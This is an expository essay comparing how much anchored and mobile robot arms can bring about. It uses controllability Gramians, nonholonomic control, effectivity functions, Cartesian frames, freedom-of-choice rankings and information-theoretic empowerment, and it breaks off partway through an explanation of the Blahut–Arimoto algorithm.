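Moving the carriage one unit along the rail and stopping it there takes 2 units of energy in two steps, with commands of 1 and −1. Doing it in three steps, with commands of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, uses 0.5 units, a quarter as much. Under a budget of one unit of energy, the ellipse of reachable states has an area of 3.1 after two steps and 7.7 after three, even though the rank is 2 in both cases.

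The energy needed can also vary greatly between targets that are equally far away. *Centrality measures and the role of non-normality for network control energy reduction* (2018) explains that reaching a target one unit away along an eigenvector of the Gramian (one of the main axes of the ellipsoid) takes at least $1/\lambda$ energy, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. *Energy cost for target control of complex networks* (2019) samples about 90,000 evenly spread targets for a fully controllable system with three dimensions, and reports that about 65% of them needed over 75% of the largest amount of energy. The problem is worst in systems with few controls. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) derives a trade-off, which no control strategy can avoid, between the number of nodes that receive commands and the energy needed to reach the most demanding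 target. A system can therefore pass Kalman's test even though many of its states take too much energy to reach in practice.

To compare bodies with a single number, one has to reduce the Gramian to a single number. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) describes several ways, including the rank, the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) and the smallest eigenvalue, which reflects the hardest direction. These can disagree about the very comparison at issue here. Imagine two robots, each described by the position of its hand relative to its base and the location of the base:

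| Robot | Gramian (diagonal entries) | Rank | Trace | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arm, bolted down | 9, 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Weak arm, on wheels | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The bolted robot scores higher on the trace, although it cannot change its location at all, and the mobile robot scores higher on the other two measures. The measures can disagree because neither robot's ellipsoid contains the other's. The trace is meant to track the average ease of control over all directions, but it is a poor guide when control in some direction is impossible.

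Squared commands are also only a rough measure of battery use. By this measure, standing still uses no energy, but a legged robot uses energy to stand.

### Why a wheeled base fails the linear test

Kalman's test assumes that a command has the same effect wherever the system is. This is false for a wheeled robot, for which "forward" means a different direction after every turn. A common model of such a base, the unicycle, has a position $(x, y)$ and a heading $\theta$, and accepts two commands, a forward speed $v$ and a turning speed $\omega$:

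$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \omega$$

Suppose the robot is standing still with $\theta = 0$. To apply the linear test, we keep only the direct effects of small commands, which gives $\dot{x} = v$, $\dot{y} = 0$ and $\dot{\theta} = \omega$. The robot doesn't move without a command, so in this continuous-time version $A$ is zero and the only nonzero columns in Kalman's matrix come from $B$. The matrix has rank 2, but there are three variables, so according to the linear test the robot can never move sideways.

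The robot can still move sideways by combining other movements, as a car does when parking. It can turn through 90°, drive to the side and turn back, or it can use smaller turns. Suppose it drives forward 0.5 m, turns left by 30°, reverses 0.5 m and turns right by 30°. It now faces its original direction, 25 cm to the right of where it began and about 7 cm ahead. If it then reverses those 7 cm, it ends up directly to the right of its starting point.

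The wheels keep the robot's sideways speed at zero, a constraint that *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles* (2022) gives as $\dot{x}\sin\theta - \dot{y}\cos\theta = 0$. This restricts the robot's velocity at each moment but doesn't restrict where the robot can end up.

The Lie bracket describes such manoeuvres mathematically. It gives the direction of the small net movement left when a system does one motion, then another, then reverses the first and then the second. For the unicycle, the bracket of driving and turning points sideways. The Chow–Rashevsky theorem applies to systems that stay still without commands. If any two configurations can be joined by a continuous path, and the system's basic motions and their repeated brackets span every direction at every point, the theorem implies that the system can get from any configuration to any other. *Implementation of Time-Varying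 Controllers for a Nonholonomic Mobile Robot* (2026) uses the theorem to show that the unicycle is completely controllable. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) quotes a similar "parking theorem", which states that a driver can get out of any parking lot larger than the car.

So two commands are enough to set three variables jointly, whereas a bolted base can set none. Someone who relied on the linear test would count only two variables for the wheeled base and underestimate what mobility adds. A base whose wheels can also roll sideways controls all three variables directly. On an open floor it can reach the same places and headings as the first wheeled base, but it needs less time and less room to manoeuvre.

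Although a unicycle base is controllable, no continuous rule that depends only on its current state can make it settle at a chosen position and heading from every nearby start. *Small-time stabilization of nonholonomic or underactuated mechanical systems* (2019) explains that this follows from a theorem of Roger Brockett's. Rules that switch abruptly between commands can make it settle there. Range concerns what some policy could achieve, so this limit does not reduce the robot's range, but an engineer who allowed only continuous rules of this kind would find the robot less capable than its reachable set suggests.

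### What an agent can guarantee

So far, each agent has known exactly what its actions would do. The corridor now has a gate between cells 3 and 4. It stays either open or shut for the whole run, and the arms don't know which at the start. A shut gate stops wheels, but an arm can reach over it.

If the gate is open, the roving arm can still produce all 32 patterns. If it is shut, the arm can light only lamps 1, 2 and 3. The arm can therefore guarantee only the 8 patterns it can produce in both cases. With one, two, three, four and five steps, it can guarantee 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 patterns respectively, and further steps don't increase the number. The long bolted arm can guarantee the same 8 patterns as before, because the gate doesn't affect it.

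This removes the roving arm's clear advantage over the long bolted arm, which was that from six steps on it could reach everything the bolted arm could. When we count only what each arm can guarantee, neither arm's set contains the other's at any horizon from three steps on. Only the roving arm can guarantee a light at the left end of the corridor, and only the bolted arm can guarantee one in cell 4, because the roving arm needs a clear path to get there.

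Game theorists have studied guarantees since at least the 1960s, mostly to describe the power of groups of players. Aumann (1961) defined two kinds of effectiveness in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* and showed that they differ. An effectivity function records, for every group of players and every set of outcomes, whether the group can force the outcome into that set. *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* uses these functions to study voting in committees.

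Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, gives the definition that fits the gate. A group $S$ is α-effective for a set of outcomes $X$ if

$$\exists\, \sigma_S \ \ \forall\, \sigma_{-S}: \quad g(\sigma_S, \sigma_{-S}) \in X$$

where $\sigma_S$ is a joint strategy of the group, $\sigma_{-S}$ is whatever everyone else does, and $g$ gives the outcome. One strategy has to work against everything. Aumann's other kind, β-effectiveness, reverses the order: whatever the others do, the group has some reply that leads to $X$, but it may need a different reply each time.

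In Peleg's example, two people each put on a white or a blue shirt. If they choose at the same time, neither can force the shirts to match, although each could match the other if she knew the other's choice. If the second person sees the first one's shirt before choosing, she can guarantee a match by copying it, even though she still has only the same two shirts to choose from.

Seeing the gate can help the roving arm in the same way. Suppose the task is to light only lamp 5 if the gate is open and only lamp 1 if it is shut. An arm that can see the gate can guarantee success in three steps. An arm that has to find out by trying to drive through needs four, because it wastes a step if the gate is shut. Sensors, like wheels, can therefore extend what an agent can guarantee. But seeing the gate doesn't add to the 8 guaranteed patterns, because the arm still can't drive through when the gate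 is shut.

A group that cannot force a proposition to be true may still be able to force it to be false. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) sorts a group's power over a proposition into four cases. The group may be able to force both the proposition and its negation (full control), only the proposition, only its negation, or neither (full inability). In the simultaneous shirt game, each person has full inability over whether the shirts match. In the gated corridor with at least two steps allowed, the long bolted arm has full control over whether lamp 4 is lit at the end, while the roving arm can only force it to be unlit, by leaving it alone.

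Wang's scheme puts the short bolted arm in the same category as the roving arm, because the lamp stays dark whatever the bolted arm does. The scheme doesn't distinguish a robot that could light lamp 4 if the gate were open from one that never could, so we still need the reachable set to tell them apart.

### Ranking agents by what they can ensure

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents a related framework that starts from an agent's options. It defines a Cartesian frame as a set $A$ of acts, a set $E$ of possible environments and a rule that gives the resulting world $a \cdot e$ for each act $a$ and environment $e$. A frame can be written as a table with a row for each act, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. For the roving arm, each row is a complete plan, and the two columns are gate open and gate shut.

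Having many commands doesn't by itself give an agent a wide range, because rows with the same entries count as one act in this framework. Without the gate, the long bolted arm has $4^3 = 64$ possible three-step action sequences, but they count as only 8 acts if we describe the world only by its lamps.

In Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, a set of worlds $S$ is ensurable if some act leads into $S$ in every environment:

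$$\text{Ensure}(C) = \{\, S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A,\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \in S \,\}$$

where $C$ is the frame and $W$ the set of all possible worlds. A set is preventable if some act keeps the world out of it in every environment, and controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable. This is α-effectiveness for a single agent, with the environment in the place of the other players. Requiring both halves avoids giving an agent credit for what would have happened anyway, such as lamp 4 staying dark beside the short bolted arm.

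The corresponding notion of reach is the image of the frame, the set of worlds that some act and some environment produce together. It is a poor measure of an agent's abilities when the environment can change things by itself. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* includes a powerless bystander who has only one option but whose image contains every possible world. If a stranger in the corridor could toggle any lamps at any time, even the short bolted arm's image would contain all 32 patterns, but the arm couldn't guarantee any of them because the stranger might always act last. The earlier counts of reachable patterns measured the arms' own abilities only because nothing else in the corridor could touch the lamps.

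Guarantees have the opposite weakness. In the slides *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) considers an agent that sees the weather and chooses whether to carry an umbrella. It can control, for instance, whether it has an umbrella exactly when it rains. He then adds a third possible environment, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Now the agent controls nothing, because it cannot prevent the meteor outcome, so any set of outcomes it can ensure must include that one. It can still ensure that it carries an umbrella if there is no meteor.

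The same thing happens in the corridor if the power might fail and leave every lamp dark. None of the three arms can then guarantee any pattern except 00000, so they all score 1, however unlikely the power cut. Comparing guarantees is informative only if we specify which mishaps to consider. A measure must use probabilities, as empowerment does, to give rare mishaps less weight than common ones.

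The framework also makes precise when one agent is at least as strong as another. Let $C$ have acts $A$ and environments $E$, and let $D$ have acts $B$, environments $F$ and the rule $\star$. A morphism from $C$ to $D$ is a pair of functions, $g$ from $A$ to $B$ and $h$ from $F$ to $E$, such that for every $a$ and $f$

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

The function $g$ translates each of $C$'s acts $a$ into an act $g(a)$ that $D$ can carry out, and $h$ guarantees that $g(a)$ always leads to a world that $a$ could have led to. If $a$ keeps $C$ inside $S$ whatever happens, then $g(a)$ does the same for $D$, so $\text{Ensure}(C) \subseteq \text{Ensure}(D)$. Garrabrant interprets the existence of such a morphism to mean that $D$ is at least as strong as $C$.

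Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who can take the coast road or the highway and then discovers a third road. There is a morphism from her old situation to her new one, because every old option is still available with the same results. There is likewise a morphism from the short bolted arm to the roving arm, because the roving arm can carry out any of the bolted arm's plans by staying in place, and the gate doesn't affect the result in either case. The containment argument therefore holds even when the environment is uncertain, as long as the mobile agent can still do whatever the anchored one can.

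Ranking agents by inclusion gives only a partial order, so some pairs are left unranked. With the gate in place and at least five steps allowed, the roving arm and the long bolted arm can each guarantee 8 patterns, but they share only the 4 that involve no lamps except 2 and 3. Neither set contains the other, so there is no morphism in either direction. The two arms are equal by count, but this assumes that a light in cell 1 is worth the same as a light in cell 4, which is a judgement about the lamps rather than the arms.

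## When two outcomes count as different

To count outcomes, we must decide which differences between them matter. Suppose lamp 3 has a dimmer with 40 settings, from off to full brightness, and the short bolted arm gets a new hand that can set the dimmer to any level in one step. The roving arm keeps its old hand, which can only switch a lamp between off and full. If every setting counts as a separate outcome, the bolted arm can bring about 40 outcomes and the roving arm at most 32. If we record only whether each lamp is lit or dark, the bolted arm can bring about 2.

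The containment argument doesn't help, because the arms have different hands and share only two outcomes: all lamps dark, and lamp 3 alone at full brightness. (A roving arm with the new hand could produce $40 \times 2^4 = 640$ outcomes.) Counting the marks on the dial doesn't help much either, because if the dial turned smoothly, the bolted arm would have infinitely many outcomes without being able to do anything noticeably new.

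Economists and philosophers faced the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. They compare opportunity sets, which are lists of mutually exclusive options open to a person. A reachable set is also a list of mutually exclusive options, each of which is an outcome, so theorems about ranking opportunity sets apply to it too. But the reasons for accepting a theorem's assumptions may not carry over, because those reasons concern the value of freedom to people.

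### Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such rankings. Let $A$ and $B$ be nonempty sets of options drawn from a finite list. Write $A \succsim B$ if $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$, $A \succ B$ if it offers more, and $A \sim B$ if they offer the same. The relation has to be transitive, and every set has to offer at least as much freedom as itself. The axioms are:

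- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ for all options $x$ and $y$. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- **Strict monotonicity:** $\{x, y\} \succ \{x\}$ whenever $x$ and $y$ are distinct. Two options offer more freedom than one.
- **Independence:** if $x$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A \succsim B$ exactly when $A \cup \{x\} \succsim B \cup \{x\}$. Adding the same new option to both sets, or removing it from both, doesn't change their ranking.

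The theorem states that only one ranking satisfies all three:

$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \ge |B|$$

Anyone who accepts the axioms must therefore rank sets by the number of options in them, a rule that Pattanaik and Xu themselves call a "naive principle".

Four outcomes are enough to illustrate the proof. In $d_{20}$ and $d_{21}$, lamp 3 is at settings 20 and 21 respectively, and the other lamps are dark. In $l$, only lamp 1 is lit, and in $r$, only lamp 5 is lit.

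1. By the first axiom, $\{d_{20}\} \sim \{l\}$. Adding $d_{21}$ to both sides gives $\{d_{20}, d_{21}\} \sim \{l, d_{21}\}$.
2. By the first axiom, $\{d_{21}\} \sim \{r\}$. Adding $l$ to both sides gives $\{l, d_{21}\} \sim \{l, r\}$.
3. By transitivity, $\{d_{20}, d_{21}\} \sim \{l, r\}$.

The same steps show that any two pairs tie. Adding $d_{20}$ to both sides of the second axiom, $\{l, r\} \succ \{l\}$, gives $\{l, r, d_{20}\} \succ \{l, d_{20}\}$, so three options beat two. Repeating these steps covers sets of every size.

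According to the third line, choosing between two barely different brightness levels offers as much freedom as choosing which end of the corridor to light.

### Which axiom fails for near-duplicates

The argument goes wrong in its first step, when we add $d_{21}$ to both sets. Someone who could only produce $l$ gains a real alternative, while someone who could only produce $d_{20}$ gains an outcome almost identical to the one they had. The two sets tied before the addition but should not tie after it, so independence fails. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, discusses a similar example, in which a traveller who can choose between a car and a train seems to have more freedom than one who can choose between a blue car and a red car. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, quotes Pattanaik and Xu's admission that independence ignores how "'close' or similar" the alternatives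 are.

Relaxing only strict monotonicity instead achieves little, even though that axiom might seem to be at fault if nobody could tell settings 20 and 21 apart and the extra setting added nothing. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, replaces it with the weaker requirement that a second option never reduces freedom, and proves that only two rankings then remain, counting and one that treats all sets as equally free. To see why, suppose that $\{d_{20}, d_{21}\} \sim \{d_{20}\}$. All pairs tie with each other and so do all single options, so $\{l, r\} \sim \{l\}$ as well, and it follows that no additional option ever adds freedom.

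Foster next keeps independence's rule about adding an option but drops its rule about removing one. The rankings that remain count options only up to some cap. None of them puts the roving arm ahead of the bolted arm with the dimmer. The two arms tie if the cap is 32 or less, and the bolted arm wins if the cap is higher.

Foster concludes that the first axiom is mainly responsible for the counting result. Without it, we could give each option a fixed positive weight and add up the weights. For example, a weight of 1/39 for each of the 39 lit settings would reduce their total to 1. But an arm that could only switch lamp 3 between off and setting 20 would then get only 1/39 credit for lighting it, even though the arm has no other option similar to setting 20. Setting 21 deserves little credit only when the agent can also produce settings like 20 and 22. Adding fixed weights cannot reflect this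 because it still satisfies independence.

Klemisch-Ahlert also proves that all such weightings agree on a comparison only when one set contains the other, as in the containment argument.

### Measuring variety

Klemisch-Ahlert's own proposal is to compare the range of the options. She treats each option as a point in a space with one axis per measurable feature. The corridor can have five axes, one for the brightness of each lamp. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and the straight line between any two points in the region. In her ranking, a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the convex hull of the existing ones.

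The dimmer's settings all lie on the line between off and full, so the 38 settings in between add nothing to the hull. Given eleven steps, the roving arm can reach every corner of a five-dimensional cube that contains this line, so it ranks higher. Klemisch-Ahlert uses hulls partly because someone who chooses repeatedly can average the extremes. For example, a lamp fully lit every other evening gives half the light over a month. But only the bolted arm can provide half brightness on a particular evening.

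Martin Weitzman's 1992 diversity measure, one of several that Cote lists, partly counts in-between options. We build the set one option at a time, and each new option adds its distance from the nearest one already included. The set's diversity is the largest total that any order produces. If switching one lamp from off to full is a distance of 1, the 40 evenly spaced dimmer settings have a diversity of about 3.5. Halving the gaps, which makes 79 settings, adds only 0.5. The roving arm's 32 patterns have a diversity of at least 31, since each pattern after the first is at least 1 away from all the others.

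Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, use attributes in place of distances. Their examples are species, and a set's diversity is the total value of all the attributes that at least one of its members has:

$$v(S) = \sum_{a \,:\, \text{some } x \in S \text{ has } a} \lambda_a$$

where $\lambda_a$ is the value of attribute $a$. Suppose that "lamp 1 is lit", "lamp 2 is lit" and so on are each worth 1, and that each of the 39 lit levels of lamp 3 is worth an extra $w$. The bolted arm scores $1 + 39w$. The roving arm scores $5 + w$, because the only level it can produce is full brightness. The roving arm therefore leads if $w$ is below $4/38$, or about a tenth of the value of lighting another lamp. A lighting designer might reasonably set it higher.

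The roving arm reaches its full score after three steps, when it can light any one lamp but few combinations. To credit the combinations it can produce later, we would have to add attributes for them.

All three approaches treat near-duplicates more sensibly than counting does, but someone first has to supply the axes, distances or attributes. Even then, an intuitive rule may not give a usable ranking. Under one such rule, whichever of two options is less similar to its nearest neighbour in a set adds more freedom to that set. Cote reports Martin van Hees's proof that no transitive ranking can follow this rule when there are at least four options.

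### Carter's physical measure

The philosopher Ian Carter looked for a measure of freedom that would not depend on anyone's judgement of which options are valuable. In *A Measure of Freedom*, Carter (1999) argues that freedom has value beyond that of the specific things one is free to do. One of his examples, as Cote recounts it, is a prisoner who is overjoyed to be released but has nothing particular in mind to do. Carter (2021) recalls in the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* that asking what it means to have more action available led him to the problem of individuating acts. A driver who puts an arm out of the window may also be signalling a turn. If every description of this movement counts as a separate act, there may be no limit to how many acts the driver performs at once.

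Carter's solution, as Cote explains it, is to identify acts with bodily movements and to divide space and time into a grid of small cells. An act is a path the body traces through the grid. Its weight depends on the physical extent of the movement and on its foreseeable effects. Where the effects of different acts overlap, the overlap counts only once. If one person's clap would start an avalanche and another's would not, the first clap counts for more, in proportion to the size of the region the avalanche would cover.

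This greatly reduces the dimmer's advantage. At every setting, the hand occupies almost the same space and the light falls on the same places, so the 40 outcomes overlap almost completely. The roving arm's movements and lamps are spread along the corridor, so it has a greater extent of available action.

Cote suggests a simpler version of the measure, which doesn't count acts and instead takes the whole region of space and time that an agent and its effects could occupy. To test whether this version favours mobile agents by construction, we can remove all the lamps from the corridor, so that neither arm can change anything except its own position. Let each cell be one unit of space and each step one unit of time. Over eleven steps, the short bolted arm can occupy only cell 3, which gives 11 units. The roving arm can be in any of three cells after the first step and any of five after each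 of the other ten, which gives $3 + 10 \times 5 = 53$. The roving arm scores almost five times as much, so this version does favour mobile agents by construction.

So the measure favours mobile agents by construction, because it counts movement itself as an achievement. That is reasonable in a theory of freedom, since someone who can leave a room is freer than someone locked inside it, even if she has nothing to do elsewhere. But under this measure, Martin's claim that the mobile robot can accomplish more would be true almost by definition.

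An anchored agent can still match or beat a mobile one if its effects spread far enough. If the light from lamp 3 fills the whole corridor, both arms can affect all five cells throughout the eleven steps, and they tie at 55 units. An arm bolted beside a sluice gate might flood a valley and so score higher than a robot that roams a warehouse.

Carter doesn't use extent alone as the final score. He adopts a formula from Hillel Steiner:

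$$\frac{F}{F + U}$$

where $F$ is the action that nobody prevents the agent from performing and $U$ is the action that someone does prevent. In the empty corridor, a roving arm that someone has bolted down would score $11/53 \approx 0.21$. But an arm built without wheels, which nobody is holding back, would score 1, the same as the roving arm. Cote objects that two people whom nobody obstructs get the same score even if one of them can do far more. The distinction between being obstructed and being unable is important in political philosophy, but a measure of what a body can bring about needs only $F$.

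Physical extent is also a poor guide to how different two outcomes are. Cote points out that eating at one pizzeria is very similar to eating at another across town, though the two options hardly overlap in space. Watching a film and marking essays on the same computer are very different, even though they overlap almost completely. Likewise, a bolted arm at a keyboard could type a recipe or a resignation letter with almost the same movements, while a mobile robot could drive to any of a hundred identical switches with much the same result. Carter could reply that the letter has further foreseeable effects, but their importance may have little to do with how much space they take up.

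### Sen's view that options matter by their value

Amartya Sen accepts the value judgements that Carter wanted to avoid. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, credits him with making workable the idea that freedom depends on the value of the available options. Sen focuses on capabilities, which Foster describes as people's real freedoms to achieve what they value and have reason to value. On this view, the difference between settings 20 and 21 matters only if someone has reason to care about it. The roving arm would rank higher if people walk through the corridor and need light along its length. The dimmer would rank higher if the corridor is a hospital ward with one patient, in cell 3, who needs different light levels for sleeping, reading and being examined.

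Foster describes a way to rank sets when we don't know what the person choosing will want. We list the preferences she might have, then rank $A$ at least as high as $B$ if the best option in $A$ is at least as good as the best in $B$ under every one of those preferences. If she might want either a light at the end of the corridor or a dim light in the middle, neither arm ranks above the other. If we know exactly what she wants, only the best option in each set matters. If we allow every logically possible preference, the ranking reduces to set inclusion, so the roving arm ranks above an anchored arm only if it can produce every outcome the anchored arm can.

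Rankings based on preferences can go wrong when people adapt to what they have. In Costella's example, Bob wants to be a doctor, but a new government closes the medical schools and he comes to prefer farming. He has lost no freedom in a ranking based on his new preferences. A factory manager who has only ever owned bolted arms may likewise stop wanting anything done at the next bench, and wheels would then have no advantage in a ranking based on her wishes. Some theorists use only preferences that it would be reasonable to hold, but Costella notes that there is no agreed definition of these. She proposes valuing options for what people can express about themselves by choosing or rejecting them, but this kind of value has no obvious counterpart for a robot arm.

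Carter objects that this approach makes the idea of overall freedom redundant, an objection Cote traces to Will Kymlicka. If an option adds to freedom only because it is valuable, its value already gives us a reason to provide it, and we don't need to mention overall freedom. Someone buying a robot could accept this, since she wants one that does useful work and may not care about its range as such. The objection is more serious for Martin's claim that agency itself has a range, because a ranking by value could change whenever the buyer's needs changed, even if both robots stayed the same.

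## Empowerment: influence measured in bits

All these rankings need someone to decide how different two outcomes are. Empowerment uses the agent's own sensors instead, so two outcomes count as different only to the extent that they lead to different observations. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. It is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its own later observations.

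Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general drive that could guide an animal or a robot when it has no particular task. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it keeps an option available. Klyubin and colleagues suggested that evolution may have favoured organisms that behave as if they sought out states with many options, since it could not prepare them for every situation. Salge and colleagues do not consider this proven, but the measure doesn't depend on it. The measure also doesn't need a list of goals, whereas POWER averages over many possible reward functions.

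### Mutual information and channel capacity

The definition starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain an observation $O$ is before it arrives:

$$H(O) = -\sum_o p(o)\,\log_2 p(o)$$

A lamp that is equally likely to be lit or dark has an entropy of 1 bit, and a lamp that is certain to be dark has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between an action $A$ and an observation $O$ is the amount by which knowing the action reduces this uncertainty:

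$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$$

Here $H(O \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the action.

Suppose the short bolted arm has one step and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to light lamp 3. The lamp's final state has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the action removes all of it, so the mutual information between the action and the final state is 1 bit. If the arm lights the lamp only one time in ten, the mutual information is 0.47 bits. The arm's body is the same in both cases, so mutual information depends on how often the agent chooses each action as well as on its body.

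Channel capacity removes the habits by taking the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce. Engineers use it to describe a noisy communication line, where it is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit information reliably. Empowerment treats the world as the line, with the agent's actions as the input and its later observations as the output. For a starting state $s_0$ and a horizon of $T$ steps,

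$$\mathfrak{E}_T(s_0) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T)} I(A_{1:T};\, O_T \mid s_0)$$

where $A_{1:T}$ is the whole sequence of actions and $O_T$ is the observation after the last one. In this original version, the agent settles on the sequence in advance and doesn't look again until the end. Because of the maximum, a badly programmed robot has the same empowerment as a well-programmed one with the same body. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, accordingly treat empowerment as a property of the body and its surroundings, and not as a score for the controller. This fits the notion of range.

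The probabilities have to describe what happens when someone sets the action, not just what usually accompanies it. Suppose a timer lights lamp 5 every evening, and the short bolted arm's program happens to toggle lamp 3 every evening. A record of these evenings would show that the arm's actions predict lamp 5, even though the arm cannot reach it. To measure influence, we would have to choose the arm's actions without regard to the time of day and see which lamps change.

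### Worlds without chance

If nothing happens by chance, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one final observation. Knowing the actions then leaves no uncertainty, so $H(O_T \mid A_{1:T}) = 0$ and the mutual information is simply $H(O_T)$. An observation with $N$ possible values has the highest entropy, $\log_2 N$, when they are all equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each reachable observation and choosing evenly among those sequences. Therefore

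$$\mathfrak{E}_T = \log_2 N$$

where $N$ is the number of distinguishable observations that the agent can reach. If the arms observe only the lamps, $N$ is the number of reachable patterns from the earlier counts. The last column below shows the result when the roving arm also senses which cell it is in.

| Steps allowed | Short bolted arm | Long bolted arm | Roving arm, sensing lamps | Roving arm, sensing lamps and position |
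|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 2 | 1 | 2.81 | 2 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.32 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.58 | 5 |
| 11 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7.27 |

Taking a logarithm preserves the order of counts. In a world without chance, empowerment based on lamps alone therefore gives the same rankings as counting patterns, including the tie between the roving arm and the long bolted arm after three steps.

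Klyubin and colleagues first demonstrated the measure in a simulated maze of 10 by 10 cells. At each step, the agent could stay where it was or move north, east, south or west, unless a wall was in the way. It sensed only its location. With five steps, it had $5^5 = 3125$ action sequences, but its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (about 11 reachable cells) in the most confined cells to 5.52 bits (about 46) in the best ones. With no walls, it could have reached 61 cells, or 5.93 bits.

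The agent's body was the same in every cell, so the differences in empowerment came entirely from its position. Klyubin and colleagues also found that cells with higher five-step empowerment tended to have a shorter average distance to all the other cells in the maze, so looking only a few steps ahead gave some information about the whole layout. Salge and colleagues point out that this cannot hold in every environment, because a world may change completely just beyond the agent's horizon.

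The maze is a poor test of whether mobility matters, since an agent that senses only its location and cannot move necessarily has zero empowerment. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give an example in which location matters partly because of what the agent can do there. A simulated taxi drives on a 5 by 5 grid, picking up a passenger at one of four marked places and delivering the passenger to another. In the states they plotted, its three-step empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, but it rose near a waiting passenger or, once the passenger was in the car, near the destination, because the taxi could change something there besides its own location.

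### What the agent can sense

Over one step, the roving arm has 1 bit of empowerment if it observes only the lamps, because moving left, moving right and waiting all leave every lamp dark. If it also senses its position, with the same corridor and actions, its four actions all lead to different observations and it has 2 bits. Sensing position doesn't increase the long bolted arm's empowerment, because that arm's position never changes.

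The comparison between the two arms depends on whether they sense their own position. If both observe only the lamps, the roving arm needs four steps to overtake the long bolted arm. If they also sense position, it needs only two, at which point it has 10 distinguishable observations against 7. In a corridor with no lamps, the roving arm would eventually have $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits from its own movements, while both bolted arms would have none. Counting position therefore makes movement itself an achievement, as it does in Carter's measure.

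A second experiment by Klyubin and colleagues separates acting from sensing. An agent moves on a grid with a box at the centre. In some versions it can push the box, and in some it can perceive where the box is. Salge and colleagues describe the five-step empowerment in all four combinations:

| | Agent perceives the box | Agent does not perceive the box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can push the box | higher near the box | the same everywhere, as if there were no box |
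| Agent cannot push the box | lower near the box | lower near the box, exactly as when it perceives the box |

When the agent can push and perceive the box, being near it adds outcomes, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent cannot perceive the box, its pushes still move it, but those changes don't count toward the agent's empowerment. A box that the agent cannot push only blocks its way, and perceiving it adds nothing because the agent's actions don't affect the box's position.

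If a robot on wheels knocks things over where it can't sense them, this adds nothing to its empowerment. Measuring everything the robot can bring about, including damage, would require replacing its observation with the full state of the world. Takahashi and Hayashi allow this variant but ask researchers to label it separately. If two robots have different sensors as well as different bases, researchers can also use the variant to find how much of the difference in their empowerment is due to the base.

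Sensors matter at the start of the run as well as at the end. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, imagine an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions. If it knows its starting coordinates, the four moves lead to four predictable results, so it has 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, knowing its move doesn't help predict the coordinates it will read afterwards, so it has 0 bits. The same can happen to the short bolted arm. If lamp 3 is equally likely to start lit or dark and the arm doesn't know which, the lamp is equally likely to end up lit or dark whether or not the arm toggles it.

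Klyubin and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to find the best sensors for a simulated agent. The agent lived on a grid with a marker substance that was most concentrated at the centre. The best sensors worked roughly like a two-dimensional position sensor near the centre but gave only a direction far from it. When the researchers let the actuators evolve instead, many different layouts reached maximum empowerment. Salge and colleagues report a suggested explanation, which is that sensors have to match the structure of the environment, whereas an agent can compensate for an unusual set of actuators by choosing suitable sequences of actions.

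### Calculating empowerment in noisy worlds

When outcomes are partly random, counting them no longer measures an agent's influence, and neither does counting its actions. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. Counting actions gives $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, although the agent can choose between only two results. If the agent picks each action equally often, the mutual information between its actions and the resulting states is only 0.08 bits, because it almost always ends up in state 1. Channel capacity gives 1 bit, which is correct for two distinct results.

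The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds this capacity by gradually improving the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. It starts from any mix that gives every action some probability, usually an even one. It then calculates, for each action $a_v$, how much the results of that action stand out from the results of the whole mix:

$$d_v = \sum_o p(o \mid a_v)\,\ln \frac{p(o \mid a_v)}{\sum_i p(o \mid a_i)\,p_i}$$

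Next, it shifts probability towards the actions that stand out:

$$p_v^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_v\,e^{d_v}}{\sum_i p_i\,e^{d_i}}$$

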